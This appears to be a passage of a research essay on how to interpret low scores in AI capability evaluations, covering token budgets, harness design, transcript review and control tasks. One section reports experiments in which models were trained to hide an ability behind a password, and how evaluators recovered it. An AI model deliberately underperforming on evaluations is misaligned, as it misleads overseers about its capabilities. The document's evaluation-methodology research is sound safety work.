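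The proof assumes that a model's behaviour on one input can be almost unrelated to its behaviour on others. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample from a narrow class of mathematical functions, where any wrong function is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so a handful of random tests would expose it. A model's hacking ability presumably lies between these extremes. Failure on 20 networks is good evidence about the twenty-first if breaking into them takes the same few skills, but much weaker evidence if success often depends on knowing one particular trick, however many times the evaluator repeats each attack.

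## How much scores rise when evaluators try harder

To learn how much a better setup would raise a score, evaluators have to change the setup and measure the difference, because repeating the same test won't show it. People who want wide margins predict that further elicitation would raise scores more on agentic tests than on knowledge tests.

The most direct evidence is about token budgets. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, published results for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, using far larger budgets than usual. At face value, their average results contradict the prediction.

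### Six models on five tests

The main experiment used six of the 12 models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The models had tools on three of the five tests. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software projects, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, which models could tackle by writing and running code. The models had no tools on the other two tests, Humanity's Last Exam (the expert questions mentioned earlier) and HealthBench, which marks answers to medical queries against physicians' criteria.

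Every model made ten attempts at every task, nearly 24,000 in total. The harness combined three simple ways of helping a model: it allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, summarised long records, and accepted up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. An attempt ended when the token budget ran out or when another language model judged that the model kept submitting the same answer. Attempts with feedback also ended at the first fully correct answer.

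McFadyen and colleagues reached seven benchmarks and 12 models by adding results that AISI had already collected for ten models on 71 hacking puzzles and five models on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network. They used these results only to study how scores grow with budget, so the averages below exclude them.

| Test | Tools | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
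| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Yes | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Yes | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | No | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The ± figures are presumably standard deviations across the six models. Where usual practice covers a range of budgets, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

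The largest gain came on a test without tools, where the average score rose from about 30% to 42%. On SWE-Bench Pro, as clearly agentic as any of the five tests, nearly doubling the budget added a third of a point. The two large gains are uncertain. Their spreads are almost as big as the gains, so some models probably gained 20 points or more and others very little. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so its 11.7-point gain amounts to less than one and a half problems. Those problems are also public, and the newer models may have been trained on them.

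### What counts as the usual budget

The averages compare very different increases. On Humanity's Last Exam, the study's budget was 78 times the usual one, but on TerminalBench it was only 1.4 times the top of the usual range. Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget (its logarithm to base 10) puts the tests on a more equal footing:

| Test | Study's budget as a multiple of the usual one | Gain per tenfold increase, in points |
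| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 10 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 78 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 625 | 0.1 |

By this measure, TerminalBench moves ahead of the exam. The figure is rough because it extrapolates the gain from a small budget increase to a tenfold one, which also widens the spread to about 7 points in each direction. Scores also tend to rise more slowly as budgets grow. But the calculation shows that TerminalBench's 1.3-point gain came from a small increase to an already large budget.

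The top of TerminalBench's range, 7.3 million tokens, is also a generous starting point because it corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit. TerminalBench limits time instead of tokens, and each task has its own limit, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to tokens by checking how many tokens their own runs had used when the time would have run out.

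A companion post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, starts from 1 million tokens instead. Raising the budget from there to 10 million improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%, and raising it to 5 million improved performance on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%. These are probably relative increases, since FrontierMath's gain of 11.7 points, from about 51% to 62%, is a relative increase of 23%. If so, the software tests gained about 13 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The room for improvement on software tests therefore looks like 1 point or 13, depending on the starting budget.

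Readers often can't tell which starting point applies to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on the seven benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. A low score from one of those 42 could have come from either end of the range.

Humanity's Last Exam is also not a good stand-in for a quiz about hazardous facts. It tests reasoning as well as recall, and a model with a larger budget can work out an answer it couldn't remember, or check a doubtful one. McFadyen and colleagues also removed the multiple-choice questions, because a model with many submissions could try every option. This left an open-answer exam taken over dozens of tries, unlike the WMDP questions. Scores on HealthBench, the other test without tools, hardly changed. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the limits of their medical knowledge, but also that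 the marking or the harness may have hidden further gains.

The study therefore did not test multiple-choice quizzes that mostly need recall, the kind of test people claim has little headroom. Headroom varied a great deal between the agentic tests, even though all of them gave the model tools.

### Second answers and fresh starts

The budget gains leave out another improvement, because the curves they come from already allow repeated answers. Published tests usually accept one answer per attempt. The average gain from a model's first answer to its best one was large on every test:

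| Test | Gain from repeated answers, in points | With feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

SWE-Bench Pro scores rose 14.4 points when models could submit repeated answers, but only 0.3 points when they had a larger token budget. Models made 90% of the gain from repeated answers within three or four submissions, usually long before they had used 16 million tokens, so the starting score in the budget comparison already included most of that gain. With the same model and tools, an evaluator who allowed one answer would have seen a much lower score than one who allowed four.

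Feedback made a statistically significant difference to success on only two tests, the exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Whether to count the gain from feedback depends on the threat. A hacker finds out at once whether a password works, so a hacking test with feedback is realistic. Someone asking a model about a dangerous chemical process has no answer key, so the 9.3-point rise without feedback is more relevant.

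Even that 9.3-point rise may be an overestimate. The scoring counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, although the model didn't know which one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most tests. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that reached a working solution generally kept it. A rise is weaker evidence of what a user could get from the model if someone else has to pick out the right answer.

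They also tested whether splitting one large budget among several shorter attempts helps. On all five tests, models were more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts sharing the full budget than in a single long attempt. The gain was 18.9 points on the exam and 28.3 on HealthBench (counting an answer as a success if it scored at least 0.38, the median), but 6.3 on TerminalBench and 2.8 on each of the other two. On most of the tests with tools, short attempts ran out of tokens before making useful progress unless the total budget was close to the maximum. The newest models benefited least from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

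### When a score has stopped rising

If a score no longer rises as the budget grows, an evaluator can rule out a shortage of tokens as the reason for it. McFadyen and colleagues needed a rule for deciding when that had happened, and they based it on the last doubling of the budget:

rate of growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, gives the rate in points per tenfold increase. They called growth weak, and the curve flat, if this rate was below 1, which means the second half of the budget added less than about 0.3 points.

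The rule is strict on large tests and unreliable on small ones. With five attempts at each of TerminalBench's 86 tasks, one late success adds 0.23 points and two add 0.47, so two late successes in 430 attempts are enough for a model's score to count as still rising. With 60 attempts across 12 FrontierMath problems, a single late success adds 1.7 points, so the score counts as flat only if no attempt first succeeded in the second half of the budget, which could easily happen by luck.

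By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the hacking puzzles at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other tests were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

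The two models that levelled off on The Last Ones probably did so for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have reached the limit of its ability at a low level, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack. Only a plateau like Sonnet 4.5's could support a claim that a model lacks a capability, and that claim would apply only to this harness.

Where scores plateau depends on the test's rules as well as on the model. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of the unsolved attempts stopped with tokens left because the model kept giving the same answer. A larger budget would not have helped those attempts, but a prompt that pushed the model to try a new approach might have. Feedback could also move a plateau. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off by 5 million tokens without feedback, and only Opus 4.6 was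 still improving, but with feedback Opus 4 was too.

HealthBench is the clearest example. Its scores stayed flat as attempts got longer but rose by 28 points when the same number of tokens was used for ten fresh starts. An evaluator who had varied only the length of attempts would have concluded that scores had no room to rise. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak growth as a property of their protocol and don't rule out larger gains with other harnesses. They used one general-purpose harness and describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what such methods can achieve.

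### Hacking tests

Hacking tests give the best evidence that agentic scores can rise when evaluators try harder. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained too, but newer ones gained more. According to AISI, many models before November 2025 levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from failures.

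Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to AISI's success rates, so further gains became increasingly expensive. Even so, at 50 million tokens the average run cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. An attacker could afford one such run far more easily than an evaluator could afford several attempts at each of hundreds of tasks.

AISI also offers an explanation for why a fixed budget lowers scores most on long tasks. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, its researchers found the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each one. A task that would take a skilled human ten times as long needed between five and ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model finished the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at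 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks, even for models that could finish it with more.

Raising the token limit also raised AISI's estimates of time horizons, here meaning the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. When the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models. Many scores are published without this limit. The longest task in the suite is 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation.

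A larger budget does not always raise a low hacking score. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government AI institutes from several countries. UK AISI led the hacking tests, which ran two openly available models, identified only as Model E and Model F, on the benchmarks Cybench and Intercode. Each model made ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 professional-level puzzles, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The models solved about one in ten.

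Model E reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but its success rate barely changed when the testers doubled the limit to 5 million tokens. They concluded that the model was using its tokens unproductively. Models E and F both made nearly all their gains before 1 million tokens, and Model F often gave up long before the limit.

Doubling the budget is a small increase compared with AISI's move from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and Model E might have solved something with a much larger budget. But if it had improved at the rate in AISI's illustrative example, from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, each doubling would have added about 5 points. That would be about 20 extra successes over 400 attempts, which the testers should have noticed. The increase did not appear, which counts against the explanation that the model just needed more tokens.

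### Different gains for different models and tasks

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared headroom on an attack test, Cybench, and a defence test, Boss of the SOC, using the same harness with different tools. Boss of the SOC is a public exercise in which an investigator searches a company's computer logs for traces of an intrusion. They capped spending per attempt, usually at $2.10, and then replayed the finished runs to see which would still have succeeded under a $0.80 limit. The models didn't know their budget, so a lower one would probably not have changed how they worked.

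| Model | Cybench at $0.80 | Cybench, full run | Defence test at $0.80 | Defence test, full run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

On Cybench, Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points from the extra money (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1). GPT-5.5 gained 2.6, because it solved most of the puzzles cheaply and had few left to solve. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gain was zero, but its run had a limit of $0.75 from the start, so replaying it at $0.80 couldn't have removed anything. Kassianik and colleagues warn against reading that zero as evidence that the model had no room to improve.

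These results fit a pattern: a model gains most from a bigger budget when the test is within its reach but still hard for it. Model E, which scored about 10%, was apparently too weak to benefit from extra tokens on Cybench, and GPT-5.5 was nearly too strong. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of its narrow hacking tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The pattern has exceptions, and no one has tested it systematically on low scores. Most of the models in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment scored well above zero on every test, so their average gains are weak evidence of how far a score near zero would rise.

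Spending more helped much less on the defence test, although it too requires many steps with tools. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit on that test to $4.20, its score went from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. They think that extra spending on Cybench gives an agent more chances to recover from a false start, while on the defence test it often pays for more searches by an agent that has already missed the important clue. If they are right, how much a score can rise depends on whether the agent can tell that it has gone wrong, not on the test's format.

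The defence test isn't purely agentic, either. Its questions have been public for years, and without tools Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%, apparently from memory or good guesses. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, earned only 13.1% without tools but 83.7% with them. So for some models, a good part of an agentic score can come from recall, which extra steps improve less.

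### Changing the harness

Seah and colleagues also tested how much success depended on the tools in the harness. They removed the tool for running Python programs in one variation and the tool for typing commands to the operating system in another, though the prompt still told the models that both were available. Success rates fell somewhat, but neither removal had a significant effect in their statistical model.

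The models worked around the missing tool. Python and the command line were both still installed, so a model without the Python tool could start Python from the command line, and a model without the command tool could run commands from inside a Python program. On Intercode, Model F used about 120 times as many tokens without the Python tool as with it, and Model E used 13 times as many. With a tight token limit, the same missing tool could have lowered the scores much more.

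Changing the prompt to ask for extra reasoning or to include a worked example didn't help either. On Intercode, Model E's average fell from 67.5% with the standard prompt to about 62% with either alternative. On Cybench, it fell from 10.5% to 9.0% with one and 10.0% with the other. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, had a clearer effect, and Model E did worse at higher values.

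These effects are small compared with the gains that o1-preview and GPT-4 Turbo made from a new harness, perhaps because the changes were of a different kind. Rewording a prompt, or removing a tool that the model can replace, leaves the agent working in much the same way, whereas METR gave o1-preview a different role, as an adviser to other agents. McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing repeated answers, which is also a change to the harness, added between 6 and 17 points. So evaluators may learn little about what a redesigned harness would achieve by making small adjustments to an existing one.

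The largest change in Kassianik and colleagues' results came after OpenAI verified the testers' account for security work, and was unrelated to budgets or tools. Before verification, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench, refusing 106 of the 117 attempts and solving the other 11. Afterwards, it scored 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the whole change to verification, since the dates and perhaps the service also differed, and Sol's score on the defence test fell from 91.4% to 78.8% over the same period. Even so, no increase in the token budget would have shown how many puzzles Sol could solve while it was refusing most of them. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero, so its score doesn't show whether it can solve the puzzles.

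### Models trained to hide an ability

When a model scores low, evaluators usually don't know how much ability the test missed. Researchers can get round this by training models to hide an ability and then trying to bring it out. In one such experiment, a team trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't, then tried to recover the ability without the password. The team also built a version with circuit-breaking, a kind of training that makes the hidden ability harder to recover.

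The study used two tests, the WMDP multiple-choice questions and a set of programming problems that required the models to write code. On the multiple-choice questions, prompting brought back the hidden ability in both kinds of model. Showing a few worked examples and starting the model's reply for it both helped, and combining methods usually worked better than using one. On the programming problems, prompting was not enough for the more resistant models. Only further training worked, either on the task or to stop the models from refusing. Steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs, did not bring the ability back in either case.

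This gives some reason to trust low scores on multiple-choice tests more than low scores on open-ended tasks. If a simple technique usually recovers a hidden ability, trying it and seeing no rise in the score is some evidence that the model lacks the ability. On the programming problems, seeing no rise would have been weak evidence, because the model had the ability and the prompts failed to bring it out. An evaluator without access to fine-tuning could have tried every prompt in the experiment and still wrongly reported that the model lacked the ability.

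The comparison is between multiple-choice and long answers, though, and neither test was agentic. The models wrote each program in one reply, without tools or feedback, so the experiment can't show what happens over a 40-step task. Researchers had also deliberately trained the models to hide the abilities being tested. Quite different methods may work when a model lacks the tools or tokens to use an ability, or when it has stored knowledge that it doesn't state. The experiment does show that how hard evaluators must try before relying on a low score depends on the kind of answer the test requires. For the programming problems, they had to train the model, which outside evaluators often can't do when a company gives them access only through its own service.

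## What the failures themselves reveal

An evaluator who can't do more elicitation can still examine the failed runs. A failed multiple-choice question usually leaves only a single letter, which looks the same whether the model lacked the fact, misread the question or was marked wrongly. An agent leaves a transcript of all its commands and their results, and often much of its reasoning. The transcript might show that the agent never noticed a vulnerable server, or that it broke into the server and then lost the connection. A low agentic score is weak evidence unless someone reads the transcripts, in which case it can be more informative than a low quiz score.

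### Sorting failures by how easily they could be fixed

METR published a procedure for reading failures in 2024, as part of its guidelines on elicitation. The evaluator first gives the model good tools and some training in using them. She then looks at the runs that still fail and sorts the failures by how hard they would be to fix:

| Kind of failure | What defines it | Examples | What to do on the final test |
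| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | Unrelated to ability, with an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks | The harness cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix, and no way to know whether more effort would help | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Let the failure stand, after trying to fix such failures on practice tasks |
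| Trade-off | An easy fix for one task that might do harm on others | The agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on practice tasks and let any that remain stand |

A failure caused by a missing fact is spurious if one sentence in the prompt would fix the problem for every task, as when the model doesn't know today's date, but real if only one task needs the fact. METR adds that if a bad habit is spurious, an attentive person without expertise should be able to spot it, and it should recur in the same direction. For example, a model might always assume a task is easier than it is.

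Evaluators could abuse these judgements to push a score down, so the guidelines say that decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score. An outsider can also read the transcripts to check that each failed run has an explanation and that the evaluator had a good reason not to repair it.

Whether a failure counts as real depends on what evaluators know how to fix at the time. In 2024, one of METR's examples of a real failure was the difficulty of compressing a long run's history so that the model could still take it in. By 2026, the software that McFadyen and colleagues used summarized automatically by default. Summaries still go wrong, but an evaluator would now try them before blaming the model. Classifying a failure as real therefore supports a claim about current methods, but is little evidence of what the model could do with next year's tools.

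### How far the categories have been tried

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as expected.

METR ran GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, on 77 tasks, and its annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. They classed 78 as spurious, 68 as real and six as trade-offs. Bad reasoning was the most common type (43 runs), followed by a flawed plan (25) and submitting an answer too early (18).

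How much spurious failures lower a score depends on how many of those runs would succeed once repaired. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and 51% of its 60 failures are spurious. If the evaluator counts all the spurious failures as successes, which the guidelines allow, the score rises to about 71%. If only 40% of the repaired runs succeed, it rises to about 52%.

METR examined ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its earlier reasoning supported. Staff rewound each run to that point, had the model generate new actions until one was free of the mistake, and let the run continue. Four of the ten then succeeded. Three of the other six failed again because the agent repeated the same action until it ran out of tokens, so a run can contain a second fault that appears only after the first is fixed.

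This is weak evidence that the failures labelled spurious are fixable. With ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. METR also chose the runs from tasks where it expected spurious failures. The experiment as described has no comparison group of runs that staff rewound and continued without filtering out the mistake, and some of those might have succeeded too. In a proper test, one team would sort a large set of failures, another would spend weeks on elicitation, and they would then check whether the failures labelled spurious were the ones that disappeared. No such test seems to have been published.

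When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it still read failures by hand, and it found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent didn't have. When METR dropped seven such tasks, the model's 50% time horizon rose by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the faulty tasks had made both models look less capable without changing the comparison between them.

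METR called this a "highly biased procedure" because it had looked only at failures. Someone who searches only failed runs for bad luck will find some and raise the score, but will miss the runs that passed when they shouldn't have. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) shows that there can be many of these. On simulated retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% when passing also required following proper procedure.

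### Who reads the transcripts

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports transcripts of more than 4 million characters, or over half a million words, in one set of research tasks. No evaluator can read hundreds of transcripts that long, so researchers have started using language models to read them.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, compared such scanners with human graders. They wrote instructions for finding four kinds of flaw, including broken tools and unclear answer formats, and had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply them to transcripts from several widely used benchmarks. The scanner for tool failures, the flaw that matters most when interpreting a low score, did worst. GPT-5.4 caught about 74% of the tool failures that human graders had confirmed, but judging from its scores, only about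 one in six of its warnings was right. Sonnet 4.6 caught 17%. These figures are rough because there were few confirmed cases.

The scanners struggled partly because a failed command does not always mean the test is broken. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, deliberately omits software packages so that agents have to install them. The scanners reported the missing packages as broken tools. But these setup problems were by far the most common reason for failure on the medium-difficulty tasks, so a low score there is weak evidence about whether a model could reproduce the research once the software was running. To decide whether a failure is spurious, a reviewer has to know what the test is for, which may not be clear from the transcript.

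Automated reading has still uncovered faults that scores hide. Mohl and colleagues cite an audit in which Wynne and Ududec of AISI used it on 6,390 transcripts. One model had refused about 30% of its tasks by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting answers. In the scores alone, those refusals would have looked like failed attempts.

Two other studies give very different impressions of automated judges. *Beyond Task Completion* checked 150 of its judge's assessments by hand and found 89.3% of them accurate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), about an agent that takes food orders, the judge caught only two of the nine recurring problems that people had found in one batch. Both results can hold, because a judge can be right about most of what it reports and still miss most of the failures present. The food-ordering judge caught mistakes within a single reply, such as a made-up statistic,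 but missed those that developed over several turns, such as the agent losing track of the order. Its scoring instructions had no category for them. A judge with the same weakness would miss many of the failures that matter in a 40-step attack.

Some faults, such as unit errors or calculations run on made-up data, don't show in the text. *AutoResearch* therefore gives its judge a working computer to recalculate suspicious numbers. The judge must also cite line numbers, file names and exact values, which lets a person check its claims.

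If a reader finds no flaws in the transcripts, an evaluator can calculate how high the flaw rate could still be, using the same arithmetic as for repeated runs. Mohl and colleagues assume that a human reader spots 80% of flawed transcripts. If 5% of transcripts are flawed, the reader will flag 4% of them all, and the chance of flagging none in 75 is 0.96^75, or 4.7%. Finding no flaws in 75 transcripts is therefore enough to reject a flaw rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. With a scanner that spots only half of flawed transcripts, the evaluator needs about 120.

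### Twenty failed runs

Suppose an agent fails a simulated break-in 20 times out of 20. The evaluator reads the transcripts and finds that 12 runs ended when a tool returned an error, and eight ended when the agent reasoned wrongly about how the target's login system worked. She had estimated a 30% probability that the model has the capability, and she expects a capable agent to succeed in 20% of sound runs.

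| What she does with the 12 tool errors | Failures that count | Estimate that the model is capable | Highest success rate not ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts them as ordinary failures | 20 | 0.5% | 13.9% |
| Sets them aside | 8 | 6.7% | 31.2% |
| Repairs the tool and reruns them, and all 12 fail on reasoning | 20 | 0.5% | 13.9% |

Only the eight reasoning failures are evidence against the capability so far, and counting only those makes the estimate about 14 times as high as counting all 20. Repairing the tool and rerunning the other 12 can justify the lower figure. She could also count the 12 as successes, but that would raise the score from zero to 60% although the agent has not yet broken into anything. Counting them as successes makes more sense when the agent has clearly done the hard part and a bug stopped it at the last step.

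It also matters when the tool broke. If it broke at step 2, before the agent reached the login system, the 12 runs provide no evidence about the agent's reasoning. If it broke at step 30, after the agent had correctly worked out the login system, then in 12 of 20 attempts the agent got past the point where the other eight failed. The agent can do that reasoning, though unreliably, so an attacker who can retry would get past that point too.

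If the agent made the same mistake in all eight reasoning failures, they share a cause and are weaker evidence than eight separate failures. If the tool had cut off the message describing the login system, the mistake was spurious after all. If one sentence of advice would have corrected the agent, the failures are reassuring about a model acting alone, but not about a skilled attacker who could give that advice.

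### How far a failed run got

A model that fails all ten attempts could be stalling at step 3 every time or reaching step 28 every time. AISI therefore reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of complete attacks on The Last Ones, its 32-step corporate network.

The average also gives a rough check on why runs fail. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished in ten runs. If every step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the run, that average would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step. The model would then finish about 21% of its runs and have only a 9% chance of finishing none in ten. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 steps, which implies about 97.6% per step and a complete attack in 46% of runs. It completed the attack in three of ten. Both models finished less often than this calculation predicts,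 perhaps because a few late steps are much harder than the rest, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

Partial progress also helps to interpret a score that has stopped rising. In the results that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low number of steps, while a newer version of Mythos Preview did so near the top. According to AISI, that version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, so its plateau is not evidence that it can't complete the attack.

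How a run ended is another clue, and it can be checked without reading a long transcript. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, nearly all failed attempts on SWE-Bench Pro ended with the model repeating an answer, but on TerminalBench 39% of failed attempts with feedback ended because the tokens ran out. The attempts that ran out of tokens were unfinished, while a model that repeats a wrong answer with millions of tokens left has at least stopped producing new answers in that harness.

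Counting steps can also mislead. The early steps of an attack may be much easier than the later ones, so a model that completes half of the steps may have far less than half of the skill the full attack requires. A run that stalls at step 11, as GLM-5.2's runs did, provides no evidence about steps 12 to 32. An evaluator could test those steps by starting the model at step 12 with the earlier work already done. This would also reasonably simulate an attacker who does the hard step personally and leaves the rest to the agent.

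### Checking that the test can detect success

Transcripts show only some of the faults in a test setup. Evaluators can look for the others with a positive control, a task in the same format that they already know the model can do. If the model fails the control as well, the setup is probably to blame.

Psychologists who study animals and infants have long needed such controls, because they can't ask their subjects what went wrong. In one classic test, an ape has to pull a string to get food. Gibbons did badly at it. In the 1960s, Benjamin Beck suggested that their long hooked hands, which suit swinging from branches, were poor at picking up a string from a flat surface. The gibbons did much better when he raised the strings so that they could grasp them, so the original test had measured their ability to pick up a string as well as their understanding.

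A control can also confirm that a failure is genuine. Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about eight months don't look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they don't yet understand that hidden things still exist. Perhaps they just can't remove the cloth. In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997), Munakata and colleagues taught seven-month-olds an action that brought a toy within reach, then put a barrier in front of the toy. The babies fetched it more often when the barrier was transparent than when it was opaque. Both cases required the same action, so difficulty performing it could not explain the difference. Babies of that age do look longer at events in which a hidden object seems to vanish, so the researchers suggested that the babies' knowledge of hidden objects was strong enough to guide looking but too weak to guide reaching.

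A good control task for an AI agent makes the same demands as the real test, except for the ability in question. Before concluding that a model can't attack a network, an evaluator might give it an equally long job of ordinary system administration in the same harness, with the same tools and token limit. If the model succeeds, the evaluator can rule out broken tools and bad memory management as general explanations for the failure. A short puzzle would be a poor control because it would end before the harness had to summarise earlier work.

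METR's guidelines include related checks. Evaluators run the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether its score is about what they expect. They can also test the procedure on a model trained to hide an ability. They should treat a low success rate on easy tasks as a warning sign, since a model that fails at everything may have a problem with its setup.

A reference model can miss faults that affect only the model being tested. The five-token limit that ruined GPT-5.4's score on SecEval did not stop the other models, so a check on any of them would have found nothing wrong. A harness can also suit one model and not another, and evaluators can't always guess which. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at under an hour in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and at 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. A control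 should therefore use the same model as the real test wherever possible.

When people complete a task, that shows only that it can be solved. In METR's tests, human contractors worked in the same environments as the agents, but METR's guidelines list faults that would affect only an agent, such as a website that blocks visitors who behave like bots. Controls are also unavoidably limited to tasks that the model can already do, so they may miss faults, such as lost memories, that appear only on longer tasks.

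### What a failure rules out in the world

Suppose the transcripts are clean, the control has passed and the failure is real. The evaluator then knows that the model couldn't do the test, but decision-makers want to know whether it could help cause the harm. The test is a proxy task, a safer or simpler substitute for the dangerous one.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart state that for failure at a proxy task to show that a model can't do the dangerous task, success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. The inference fails if the model can reach the same goal by an unexpected route. For example, a model that can't write code to exploit a software flaw might still break in by sending an employee a convincing email and getting the password.

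As with elicitation, they think evaluators may be able to justify this condition for misuse by people, but they see no clear way to justify it for a model acting on its own, because the model might find a route that wouldn't occur to a person.

A low score on a knowledge test rules out a harm only if the harm requires the knowledge, the user doesn't already have it, and neither the user nor the model can get it elsewhere. Suppose a careful quiz leaves only a 2% chance that the model knows a certain technique, but a model that doesn't know it could find it with a search tool 40% of the time. The probability that the model could supply the technique is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.4, or about 41%. These conditions are more likely to hold for unpublished laboratory know-how than for anything in a textbook.

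Agentic tests meet the condition more often, but a realistic format doesn't guarantee it, and success on a realistic test doesn't guarantee practical success. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on real software projects. Its submissions passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but staff reviewed some of them by hand and found none good enough to add to the project without changes.

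The gap between knowing and doing is clearest in biology. By 2025, language models were doing very well on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this translated into practical help. Their randomised trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

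High scores on knowledge tests therefore need not mean that a model gives novices much practical help. This is mildly reassuring about weaker models, because if models that knew most of the answers helped so little, a model that knows few of them would probably help even less. But the trial's result is itself a low score, based on only four completions in one group and five in the other. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a true effect at the top of that range would nearly double the completion rate.

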